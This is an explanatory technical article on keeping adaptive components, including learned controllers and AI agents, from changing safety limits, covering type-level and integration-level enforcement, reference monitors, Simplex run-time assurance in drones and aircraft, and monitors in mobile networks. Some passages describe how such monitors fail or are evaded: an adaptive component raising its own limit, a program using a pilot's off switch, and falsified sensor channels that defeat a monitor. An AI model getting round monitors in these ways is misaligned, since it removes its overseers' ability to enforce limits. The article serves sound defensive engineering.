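# Keeping adaptive components from changing safety limits: separation by type and by integration

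## What it means for a safety limit to be out of an adaptive component's reach

Many machines and programs contain an *adaptive component*, a part that changes its own behaviour while it runs. Examples are a heating controller that learns when a household gets up and an AI agent that revises the plan it works from. There is usually also a limit that must stay where the designers put it, such as a highest temperature or a largest dose. This limit is a *protected bound* if the adaptive component may read it but must not change it. The *enforcement layer* is the fixed part of the system that checks the component's output and replaces it where necessary. It is also called a monitor, governor, shield or kernel, depending on the field.

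An adaptive component works by changing numbers, and the bound is often another number in the same machine, so keeping them separate takes engineering. A learning procedure that maximises a comfort score will raise a temperature limit if that improves the score and nothing prevents it. A programming mistake can have the same effect. Designers have two ways to put the bound out of reach. *Type-level enforcement* uses the rules of a programming or specification language to check a program, or a revision of one, before it runs or takes effect, and rejects it if it would change the bound. *Integration-level enforcement* relies on how the running parts are connected, including the use of separate processes, permissions, keys and hardware. Most important is which part has access to the actuator, the device that acts on the physical world.

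### One water heater, built two ways

A household water heater might have a tuner that tracks when people draw hot water and how much electricity the heater uses, and learns from this the best target temperature between 45 and 60 °C. That is the tuner's *admissible envelope*, the range the designers allow it to choose from. Separately, heating must stop at 65 °C.

In the type-level version the tuner is a function in a language with static types:

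```
Limits  = { cutoff : Temperature }
Tunable = { target : Temperature from 45 to 60 }

tune : (Observations, Limits) → Tunable

step(limits, obs) = (limits, tune(obs, limits))
```

Every tuner of this type receives the cut-off and can use it in calculations, but returns only one number, the target. A tuner that returns a new cut-off does not match the type, so the compiler rejects it before the heater runs it. If the tuner contains a neural network, retraining changes the weights and therefore the number in the `target` field, but not which fields the result contains.

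This argument assumes a language in which a function can affect the rest of the program only through its result. In C, a tuner with the same apparent type could write directly to the cut-off's memory address. Few type systems check numeric ranges, so in most languages the envelope would also need a small fixed function to build the `Tunable` record and reject a target of 70 while the heater runs.

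The integration-level version requires nothing of the tuner's code. A separate device, with its own thermometer and processor, sits between the tuner and the heating element, and only this device is wired to the heating relay. The tuner sends it requests for heat. The device closes the relay if its thermometer reads below 65 °C and opens it otherwise. It stores the 65 °C limit in memory that no message from the tuner can write, so even an attacker with complete control of the tuner could not change the limit.

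The two versions differ in what they can check as well as in where they check it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares checks made before a program runs with monitors that work alongside it. A check made beforehand must reach a yes or no in finite time for every program, and no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether they will ever perform some forbidden action. Type checkers therefore reject some harmless programs as well. For instance, the compiler would reject a tuner that returned the old cut-off unchanged, even though it would do no damage. A run-time monitor avoids the difficulty by waiting until the forbidden action is about to happen, so given the same information it can enforce strictly more. However, it slows the program down and may detect a violation only after the program has done part of its work.

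Real systems sometimes use both. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes a small software kernel for the inside of a traffic light controller, specified as an abstract data type (a data structure that other code can access only through a fixed set of operations) and sketched in Ada. Traffic lights already had a hardware unit outside the controller that forces the lights into a safe flashing state when it detects a conflict. Ammann wanted to keep this unit because it catches short circuits and power faults that no software inside the controller can detect. But it applies one weak rule to every junction, a minimum delay of 2.6 seconds. If a traffic engineer specifies 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red for one direction, a faulty controller that waits only 5 seconds passes the hardware check but fails the kernel's, which uses the timings for that junction. The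 kernel can also suppress the bad command before any driver sees it and log it as a software fault. The kernel was a feasibility demonstration, and Ammann derived the Ada code only informally from the specification.

### The invariant and what lies outside it

An *invariant* is a statement that holds in every state a system can reach. Write *L*ₜ for the heater's cut-off at time *t*. The basic invariant is then

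*L*ₜ = *L*₀ for every *t* ≥ 0.

In the typed version, the proof is by induction. The statement holds at time 0, and each call of `step` copies the limits unchanged, so if it holds at one moment it holds at the next. In the device version, we prove it by checking each message the device accepts and confirming that none writes to the cut-off.

A heater can always satisfy this invariant and still boil its water. An installer might connect the tuner directly to the relay for a "boost" mode, so that the cut-off stays at 65 but nothing checks the water temperature against it. Limescale might also cover the thermometer, making it read 58 when the water is at 70.

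Timing also matters. A heating element stays hot after the relay opens, so if the stored heat can raise the water by another 3 °C, the device has to act at 62 °C to keep the water from exceeding 65 °C. Backup-controller designs for aircraft and drones use the same calculation, since a simple, proven controller must take over while it can still keep the craft within the limit. In the typed version, a tuner can be well typed and still never finish its calculation, which blocks any check that comes after it in the same program.

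The invariant also does not establish that 65 °C was the right cut-off. It covers only changes that the adaptive component could cause, so a plumber can still change the cut-off with a screwdriver, and a manufacturer can change it with a firmware update.

Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a kernel, a small fixed component, can rule out certain *faults of commission*, in which a system does something it must not. In Ammann's restatement of the theory, the kernel must control every variable in the safety statement *P*, and no behaviour outside the kernel may be able to make *P* false. In symbols, *P*(α) must hold for every α in op\*, the set of all sequences of operations from inside or outside the kernel. In the device version, "the cut-off equals its initial value" meets both requirements. So does "the relay is open whenever the device's latest reading is 65 or more",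 if we ignore the moment it takes to switch. "The water is never above 65 °C" does not, because the device controls the relay, not the water. Guaranteeing that statement would also require facts about the thermometer, the element and the tank, which no kernel supplies.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of what an enforcement layer needs comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile and able to write programs. The answer was the *reference monitor*: a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any program, data or device with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

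- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that others can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs bypasses the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these requirements to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system did input and output for the user with that confinement mostly switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and test teams had repeatedly broken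 into it. Anderson was wary of using such tests as evidence in any case, because a team's failure to break in shows only that the state of the system is unknown. For the same reason, the fact that an adaptive component has not moved its limit so far is weak evidence that it cannot.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the always-invoked requirement *complete mediation*, which means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. In the heater, every path by which electricity can reach the water must run through the cut-off. The boost line bypasses the cut-off but leaves the invariant intact, so a proof of the invariant alone does not establish complete mediation.

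The part that must be small is the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not it deserves to be. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, point out that designers must justify the boundary they draw by showing that nothing outside the base can make it fail. Sensors and actuators stay inside the base. In the device version of the heater, the base consists of a thermometer, a short program and the processor it runs on, a relay and some wiring. In the typed version, the base also includes the compiler, the fixed loop around the tuner, and whatever operating system and processor the tuner shares with the check. A larger base takes more work to verify. According to Jackson and colleagues, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its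 proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

A heater's monitor can be small because it has to check only one temperature. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot meet all three of their requirements: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and catching the dangers it exists for. For example, a monitor that reads laser reflections must tell snowflakes from obstacles. Without a method for doing so, it will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, but adding one may make it too complicated to verify. More recently, *Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applies the reference monitor to automated planners, including language models, that manage network security. It leaves the planner outside the trusted computing base and treats even well-typed requests from the planner as possibly unsafe.

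### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Let σ stand for one run, a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Schneider showed that an enforceable rule must have three features:

- It judges each run by itself. There is a test that every possible run σ has to pass, with no comparison between runs.
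- A failed beginning stays failed. If a finite run fails the test, so does every continuation of it.
- Failure shows in finite time. If σ fails, some finite beginning of σ already fails.

Rules with these features are what computer scientists call *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. "Never close the relay while the latest reading is 65 or more" is an example. "The water will be hot eventually" is not a safety property, because the water could still become hot after any finite stretch of cold. "The heater's electricity use reveals nothing about whether anyone is at home" is not one either, because checking it requires comparing runs with people in the house to runs without.

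Some safety properties are still unenforceable because, as Schneider pointed out, a monitor can stop a program but not the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A rule is unenforceable if an observe-only action, such as a tick of the clock, can break it. For the heater, "after a reading of 65 the relay stays open for three minutes" is enforceable, because only closing the relay can break it. "The water reaches its target within thirty minutes" is not, because the passing of time alone can break it and cutting the power will not help. Hamlen and colleagues found that Schneider's conditions, even with the added requirement that a computer can carry out the test, admit some rules that no monitor can enforce.

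By this standard, "the water never exceeds 65 °C" is not directly enforceable either, since a monitor can observe a rise in temperature but cannot block it. Designers instead enforce a stricter rule about the relay and rely on physics to keep the water within the limit. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one it implies, but also forbids some runs that were fine. Opening the relay at 62 °C, for example, wastes a little capacity. The strictest rule forbids everything, so the heater would be safe but would never heat the water.

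Schneider also gives a warning that applies to complete mediation. A rule about sending messages protects only if its formal definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one, including ways deep in the system. If a heater had a second element, powered by a solar panel, that the specification left out, the heater would satisfy a proof about the first element and still scald people.

### Classing adaptations by their effect on safety

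What the tuner's changes can affect determines how much has to be proved about the tuner itself. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, sort adaptations into four types by their effect on safety-critical functions and on the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Their example is also a water heater, apparently an industrial one, and the hazard is water flowing out at above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. A managing program adjusts the settings of the controller that drives the heating element.

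A *Type 0* adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions. Designers usually achieve this with an independent safety monitor. In the heater example, the monitor measures the outflow, closes a valve and cuts the power within the 2 seconds. The safety case must then include an argument that the monitor works reliably and that no adaptation can interfere with it, but it need not show that the adaptations are well chosen.

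In *Type I*, the adaptation affects safety, but designers have defined every permitted setting in advance and shown that each one is safe in all the conditions in which the heater may operate. The number of permitted settings may be finite or infinite. The safety case must also show that the program never leaves the permitted set and that switching between settings is safe.

*Type II* settings are safe only under extra conditions, such as fast-flowing water below 2 °C for one aggressive setting. Before switching to that setting, the program has to gather evidence that the local supply meets those conditions. It then has to record the narrower conditions in a safety case that changes as the system runs.

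In *Type III*, nobody has defined the options beforehand. The managing program might produce a new neural network to control the heating, test it in simulations and install it if it passes. The simulations can always miss something, so the program also tracks warning signs, such as how much time the water spends within 5% of the limit.

Under this scheme, the household tuner with its separate cut-off device is Type 0, provided someone can justify calling the device independent. That would be harder if the cut-off shared a thermometer or a processor with the tuner. Without the device, the tuner could still be Type I if the designers showed that every target from 45 to 60 °C is safe in all conditions. Using a learning algorithm does not determine the type, since the same algorithm is Type I when it picks among proven settings and Type III when it generates new ones.

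Diemert and Weber have tried the scheme only on their own example, and they concede that for a real heater they would probably just recommend the monitor. The scheme is useful for showing how a monitor reduces what developers have to prove. They can focus on showing that one small device works and is independent, instead of accounting for everything the adaptive component might do. If the system is too complicated for such a device, or the monitor itself adapts, they still have to account for all of that behavior.

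Anyone assessing a system of this kind therefore needs answers to four questions:

1. What may adapt, and within what range?
2. What is fixed, and who may change it? A limit that no software can touch may still be one menu away for an operator.
3. What blocks the adaptive component from changing the limit or going around it: a compiler, a process boundary, a missing wire?
4. What stays open once that block works exactly as designed?

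## Drones and aircraft: a backup controller that takes over before a limit is crossed

The water heater's cut-off can make the heater safe by removing power, but a device that overrules an aircraft's adaptive component must also fly the aircraft until the danger has passed. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which later work traces to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Its *advanced controller* flies the aircraft most of the time, although nobody has proved it safe. This controller can be a neural network, a complicated optimiser or a human pilot, and an adaptive component would go here. The *backup controller* is slower or cruder, but simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the aircraft within the limit. A *decision module* monitors the aircraft's state and determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.

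Engineers call this kind of arrangement *run-time assurance*. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers need not repeat the safety verification each time the advanced controller changes. This matters a great deal for an adaptive component, which may change constantly. The tutorial also warns that developers should still have some confidence in the advanced controller.

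### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted at the student over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had entered service less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

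In this system the advanced controller is the human pilot, and the backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling to wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the software starts the manoeuvre, and it ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

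*Point of Recovery* (2016), in the US Air Force's magazine Airman, traces automatic ground collision avoidance to the 1980s. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot physician, found that this analysis had left out flying hours. With them included, most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not from combat or mechanical failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in December that Israel's F-16s will get the system, in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).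 It cites Lockheed Martin's count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

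The designers let pilots interrupt the manoeuvre, choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, or switch the system off. They also made it inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The off switch helped the system win acceptance with a human pilot as the advanced controller. If an adaptive program took the pilot's place, the designers would have to prevent the program from using the switch.

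### The SOTER module and its theorem

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built the Simplex architecture into a programming language for robots. The framework is now eight years old, but it is still a good one to study because it spells out what must be true for a takeover to work. A SOTER program consists of *nodes*, small processes that run at fixed intervals, read messages from named channels called *topics*, and publish messages to others. The programmer protects an untrusted node by placing it in a *run-time assurance module* with six parts:

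- the advanced controller;
- the backup controller, which SOTER calls the safe controller;
- the decision module, which the compiler generates;
- Δ, the time between two checks by the decision module;
- *Safe*, the set of states that the robot must never leave;
- *Safer*, a smaller set inside *Safe*, where the advanced controller may have control back.

*Safe* is the protected bound. The programmer fixes it before the flight, and the advanced controller's messages cannot alter it.

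Write Reach(*s*, any, *t*) for all the states the robot could get into within time *t*, starting from state *s*, whatever commands it receives. Reach(*s*, backup, *t*) is the same with the backup in control. Every Δ, the decision module applies two rules:

- If the backup has control and *s* is in *Safer*, give control to the advanced controller.
- If the advanced controller has control and Reach(*s*, any, 2Δ) is not wholly inside *Safe*, give control to the backup.

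Otherwise nothing changes. A module is *well-formed* if it meets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often | The compiler |
| P1b | Both controllers publish to the same topics | The compiler |
| P2a | Reach(*Safe*, backup, ∞) ⊆ *Safe*: the backup never leaves the safe set if it starts there | A separate proof or reachability tool |
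| P2b | From any state in *Safe*, the backup eventually brings the robot to a point from which it stays in *Safer* for at least Δ | A separate proof or reachability tool |
| P3 | Reach(*Safer*, any, 2Δ) ⊆ *Safe*: from the smaller set, no commands can take the robot out of *Safe* within 2Δ | A separate proof or reachability tool |

The theorem is that a well-formed module preserves this invariant:

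(backup in control and *s* ∈ *Safe*) or (advanced controller in control and Reach(*s*, any, Δ) ⊆ *Safe*).

In both cases the robot is inside *Safe*, so if the invariant holds at the start, the robot never leaves. The proof covers each possible outcome of a check. If the backup keeps control, P2a is enough to guarantee safety. If the advanced controller takes over, P3 guarantees safety for 2Δ, and the next check comes after only Δ. If the advanced controller already has control and passes the check, safety is guaranteed for another 2Δ. If it fails, the previous check still guarantees safety for one more Δ. The backup runs at least once in that time, and P2a guarantees safety from then on. The theorem does not need P2b, which ensures that the robot does not stay in backup mode forever.

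None of these steps depends on how the advanced controller works. They cover every command it could send, including commands it will send only after it has learned something new. Developers do need to know the full range of possible commands, such as the greatest thrust, because the theorem does not hold if a command falls outside that range. The module may also be more cautious than it needs to be, because it guards against manoeuvres that the advanced controller might never attempt. Desai and colleagues note that a narrower analysis could use the controller's actual behaviour, but the controller would then no longer be a black box. With an adaptive controller, developers would also have to redo that analysis after each change.

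### Braking before a wall

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and has a decision module that checks every 0.1 s. "The drone has not hit the wall" will not do as the definition of *Safe*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. P2a rules out such states, so *Safe* must contain only states from which the drone can still stop:

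distance ≥ speed² / (2 × braking) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m at top speed.

The decision module looks two check periods ahead. With a check every 0.1 s, the drone can travel up to 0.4 m in that time, so control must pass to the backup at 1.4 m. With a check every 0.2 s, it can travel up to 0.8 m, so control must pass at 1.8 m.

Both periods are necessary. If a check finds the drone 1.41 m from the wall, the advanced controller keeps control. At the next check the drone is at 1.21 m, and the decision module switches to the backup. The backup might not run for another 0.1 s, by which time the drone is at 1.01 m. The drone then takes 1.0 m to brake and stops one centimetre from the wall.

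A slower drone can get closer to the wall before the backup takes over, but the calculation has to allow for acceleration. If the drone is flying at 1 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s², it could cover 0.24 m in 0.2 s and reach 1.4 m/s, from which it needs another 0.49 m to stop. The backup therefore takes over at 0.73 m. A backup that only brakes would satisfy P2a but not P2b, because it would leave the drone hovering a centimetre from the wall, too close for the advanced controller to regain control. To satisfy both, the backup also has to move the drone away from the wall.

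### What the compiler can check

In Desai and colleagues' example, the advanced controller runs every 10 ms, the backup has a period of 60, and the module has a Δ of 150. Both controllers publish to a topic called `controlAction`. A compiler can compare those numbers and names. The declaration also contains two functions that the programmer writes. One tests whether a state is in *Safer*, and the other tests whether the drone could leave *Safe* within 2Δ.

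Desai and colleagues say the compiler checks that a module is well-formed, but they place the method for checking P2 and P3 outside the paper's scope. SOTER's type-level enforcement covers the connections between the parts, and the physics has to be proved separately. A program whose functions contained the wrong braking figure would therefore still compile, though the theorem would not apply to it. For their drone, Desai and colleagues generated the backup controller with a tool called FaSTrack and computed the switching region with another, the Level-Set Toolbox.

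The connections also have a gap. A node's messages go out only if a flag set by a decision module allows it, and the compiler's generated C code keeps these flags in a shared global data structure. The theorem assumes that the advanced controller, which may call a third-party library, never writes to that memory. This is the same problem as with the tuner in C, and ruling it out would require separate processes or memory protection.

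### The drone experiments

The case study was a drone patrolling a city with no wind and with stationary obstacles known in advance. Desai and colleagues assumed that the drone's position estimates were accurate, and falsified readings would defeat the decision module. The researchers protected low-level flight control, the battery, and route planning.

The advanced flight controller came from PX4, an open-source autopilot. It flew fast but overshot at high speed and sometimes hit obstacles. It flew a course of four points in an average of 10 seconds, compared with 24 for the backup alone and 14 for the protected combination of the two. The battery module ordered a landing if the worst possible discharge over 2Δ would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. To test the route planner, the researchers inserted bugs into a standard planning algorithm so that some of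 its routes ran through obstacles, then wrapped the planner in a module that checked its routes.

They then ran a stress test of 104 simulated hours, in which the drone flew about 1,505 km between random points. The advanced controllers had control for more than 96% of the time. Backups took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the backup did not run in time. The backup was therefore too late in 34 of 143 cases, or nearly a quarter.

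Condition P1a was false in the runs that crashed, so the crashes do not contradict the theorem. The compiler had checked the declared periods, but the software relied on ordinary operating-system timers, which do not guarantee that a process runs on schedule. In the wall example, a further delay of 0.1 s would make the drone start braking 0.81 m from the wall instead of 1.01 m, and it would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which does guarantee schedules, would prevent these crashes, but they left that to future work. They also flew the generated code on a real drone, but the crash figures come only from simulation.

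### Timing in later systems

In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved the framework to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software for building robots. This made SOTER easier to use with other robots but weakened its link to the theorem. In the ROS version, Δ is measured in waypoints along the planned route instead of time. A drone might take half a second or five seconds to reach its next two waypoints, so looking two waypoints ahead does not show that the backup will run soon enough. The programmer also has to write the decision logic, which the original compiler generated. Shivakumar and colleagues describe the checks as nearly instantaneous but report no measured times or worst-case limits.

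In one of their two simulated case studies, a drone explored a small walled area using a planner that had no information about the walls. The drone stayed further from the walls when the system looked two waypoints ahead instead of one. In the other, two wheeled robots made deliveries, with separate monitors for collisions, the edge of the permitted area, and battery charge. In the 2018 framework, modules can be combined without losing their guarantees if they share no nodes or output topics. That result does not cover the delivery case, because all three monitors choose a backup for the same part of the robot. The programmers ranked the monitors by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aircraft, where a system that deals with the most urgent danger first might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

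An enforcement layer can act between checks instead of adding a margin to cover that time. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a car that must stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. The layer predicts how distance and speed will change, and can issue its own command between ticks of the controller's clock. In one example, it delays a command to accelerate from 1.0 s to 1.29 s, inserts a command to hold speed at 5.22 s, and starts slowing the car at about 10.67 s, when no controller command was due. This gives finer control, but the layer must finish its predictions in time and the actuators must accept commands at any moment.

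Other designs are less cautious. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes one that lets the advanced controller leave the region where the backup is known to work if it first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back. The enforcement layer simulates the sequence and stores it. If the advanced controller later fails to supply a valid sequence, the layer carries out the stored one and then leaves the backup in control.

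### When the safe set is itself learned

For a complicated robot, engineers may be unable to calculate *Safe*, so they may train a neural network to estimate it. The result is often a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that gives each state a number. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If *B* meets these conditions, the chance of ever leaving the safe set from a starting state *x*₀ is at most *B*(*x*₀), so if *B*(*x*₀) is 0.05, the risk is at most 5%. But a learned *B* may rise on average in states missing from its training data, or after the robot or its surroundings change.

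Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the condition while the robot operates. Their monitor tracks a number *M*, which starts at 1 and grows when *B* rises. At each step, it multiplies *M* by 1 + *λδ*, where *δ* is the change in *B* and *λ* is a weight it chooses before the step from earlier changes. If the certificate is valid, *M* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/*α* during a run is at most *α*. With *α* at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 20.

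The researchers tried this on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The safe set was a fixed box around the workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180° or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each fault ten times on each of three tasks. Without intervention, the arm left the box in 83 of the 180 runs (46%). With an alarm that stopped the arm and locked its joints, it left in 22% of runs at the standard alarm threshold and in 19 runs (11%) when the threshold was lowered early on. Lowering the threshold weakened the guarantee by raising the formula's false-alarm limit from 10% to about 27%, though in practice no fault-free run raised an alarm.

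Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for the monitor to gather enough evidence. The 1.4 m switch is designed to leave time to brake, whereas this monitor only tests whether the certificate still fits the robot's behaviour and is not guaranteed to raise an alarm before an exit. It can also raise an alarm when no exit occurs. In one of the simulated benchmarks, 47% of runs set off an alarm, though none left the safe set.

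Cao and colleagues also use the recorded runs to retrain the certificate, the controller or both between runs. In another benchmark, retraining both cut the share of unsafe runs from 43% to 0.04%. The boundary of the safe set stays fixed, but the evidence that the robot will remain inside it now depends on learning. The researchers acknowledge that a retrained certificate may be wrong even if it raises no alarms. An enforcement layer that becomes more permissive as it learns would need a proof that also covers the learning.

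### Run-time assurance in 2025 and 2026

The Simplex idea is now part of ordinary engineering practice for learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, a published standard for unmanned aircraft. Its first version followed the Simplex pattern, and its second also allows other kinds of filter. One such filter changes the advanced controller's command only as much as the safety conditions require, instead of switching to a backup controller. This makes the correction smoother but takes more computing. *GURU* (2026), a paper on a system of AI agents for engineering work, reports that run-time assurance has spread to flight control and spacecraft, and that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint process standard for learned components in aviation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents run-time assurance as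 a complement to testing and verification before deployment, which cannot cover everything a learned system will meet.

Current research mostly addresses assumptions in the original design. SOTER assumed accurate information about the drone's position, but the learned component is now often the one that interprets camera images. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception and points out that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection when they all share the same flaw. Each machine can have its own decision module, but *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes safety across many interacting controllers as a much harder problem than safety for one. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work on autonomous driving checks for immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving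 the road. A vehicle can pass these checks and still follow a command that leaves it without enough energy or time to reach its next checkpoint.

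## Mobile radio networks: when the monitor's own measurements are falsified

A backup controller can take over in time only if the decision module has accurate information about the machine's state. In a mobile network, much of that information comes from customers' phones, and an attacker can be one of those customers. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out how many measurements can be falsified while the run-time assurance guarantee still holds.

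In a radio access network, base stations connect phones to an operator. Each station serves areas called cells, and control software shifts load between cells or switches some off at quiet times to save energy. Open RAN, an architecture that lets operators combine parts from different vendors, allows third-party applications to do this on a controller that reacts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. In Al-Eryani's model, one of these applications is a learned policy, the adaptive component. The protected bound is an overload limit of 1 unit on how far any cell's load may deviate from its target. A monitor switches control to a verified backup when the load leaves the *trigger set*, a smaller set within that limit from which the backup can still recover.

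The attacker can influence the learned application and write any values into *q* of the monitor's measurement channels, but cannot change the limit, the switching rule or the backup. The invariant from the water heater example, that the limit equals its initial value, therefore holds throughout the attack.

*KPI Poisoning* (2025) describes how an attacker can feed false reports to an Open RAN controller, either by altering reports on their way from the base station or by taking over the base station's software. False reports could lead the controller to switch off a group of busy cells to save energy, cutting off many phones. AI planners in edge networks are similarly vulnerable if someone manipulates the context they work from.

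### How many false channels a monitor can tolerate

Suppose three sensors measure the load of one cell, and at most one of them gives a false reading. The true deviation is 1.3, which is over the limit, but the attacker makes one sensor show 0.2. The monitor receives 1.3, 1.3 and 0.2. It can conclude that the deviation is 1.3, because if it were 0.2, two readings would be false.

With only two sensors, the monitor receives 1.3 and 0.2. One reading must be false, but nothing shows which, so the monitor cannot determine whether the cell is overloaded. Three sensors are also too few if two are falsified, because the attacker can make both report 0.2, and the correct sensor will then look like the false one.

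In general, tolerating *q* false sensors requires 2*q* + 1 sensors of the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a version of this rule for sensors that measure different things. Any two different states of the system must produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point during the observation. Engineers call this condition *2q-sparse observability*. A sensor can count even if it does not measure the changed quantity directly. In the radio network, for example, load that leaves one cell arrives at its neighbours, so a neighbour's sensor may reveal the change a few steps later.

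Al-Eryani's main theorem extends the condition to run-time assurance. It assumes that measurements contain no noise, that the backup takes over without delay, that the monitor hands over control only once the state has left the trigger set, and that the attacker keeps to the same channels throughout. Under these assumptions, the network stays within its limit, whatever the learned application does and whatever the attacker writes on *q* channels, if and only if the channels left after removing any 2*q* still determine the state. Al-Eryani reports that an attacker who rotates between channels can defeat networks that withstand an attack on fixed channels.

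The monitor needs only the quantities that the limit covers, which may be less than the whole state. A second theorem therefore requires it to determine only the safety-relevant part of the state. If a matrix *H* picks out that part, every difference *z* that the remaining channels cannot detect must satisfy *Hz* = 0.

On a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the network tolerates one false channel when the limit covers every cell, two when it covers a single cell, and three when it covers only the total load. A limit on three alternating cells brings no gain over limiting every cell. Across 32 other layouts, limiting the total load instead of every cell raised the number of false channels tolerated in 78% of cases, but never when the cells formed a chain. The gain comes from weaker protection, since a limit on total load permits one overloaded cell if another is idle enough.

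### Why no better detector can help

The "if" half of the theorem is straightforward. When the condition holds, the monitor can work out the true state despite the falsified channels, so the usual argument for a backup controller applies. Al-Eryani proves the "only if" half by constructing an attack.

Suppose four sensors measure one cell and an attacker controls two of them. The true deviation is 1.3, but the attacker makes those two sensors report 0.2, so the monitor receives 1.3, 1.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Either the cell is overloaded and the last two readings are false, or the cell is fine and the first two are false. Both explanations require exactly two false sensors. If the cell is fine, a monitor that acts only outside the trigger set must not act. It receives the same readings when the cell is overloaded, so it does not act then either.

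The general proof works in the same way. Let *b*ₖ be a harmless course of the network over steps *k*, and let *z* be a difference that shows on only 2*q* channels. If the matrix *A* describes how the network changes from one step to the next, the true state during the attack is

*x*ₖ = *b*ₖ + *αA*ᵏ*z*.

The attacker controls *q* of the 2*q* channels and subtracts the effect of *αA*ᵏ*z* from their readings. The other *q* channels still show the effect, but they would show the same values if the true state were *b*ₖ and someone had falsified them instead. The readings are identical in both cases, so extra computing power or training data cannot help the monitor tell the two cases apart, even when the attacker makes *α* large enough to push the true state past the limit.

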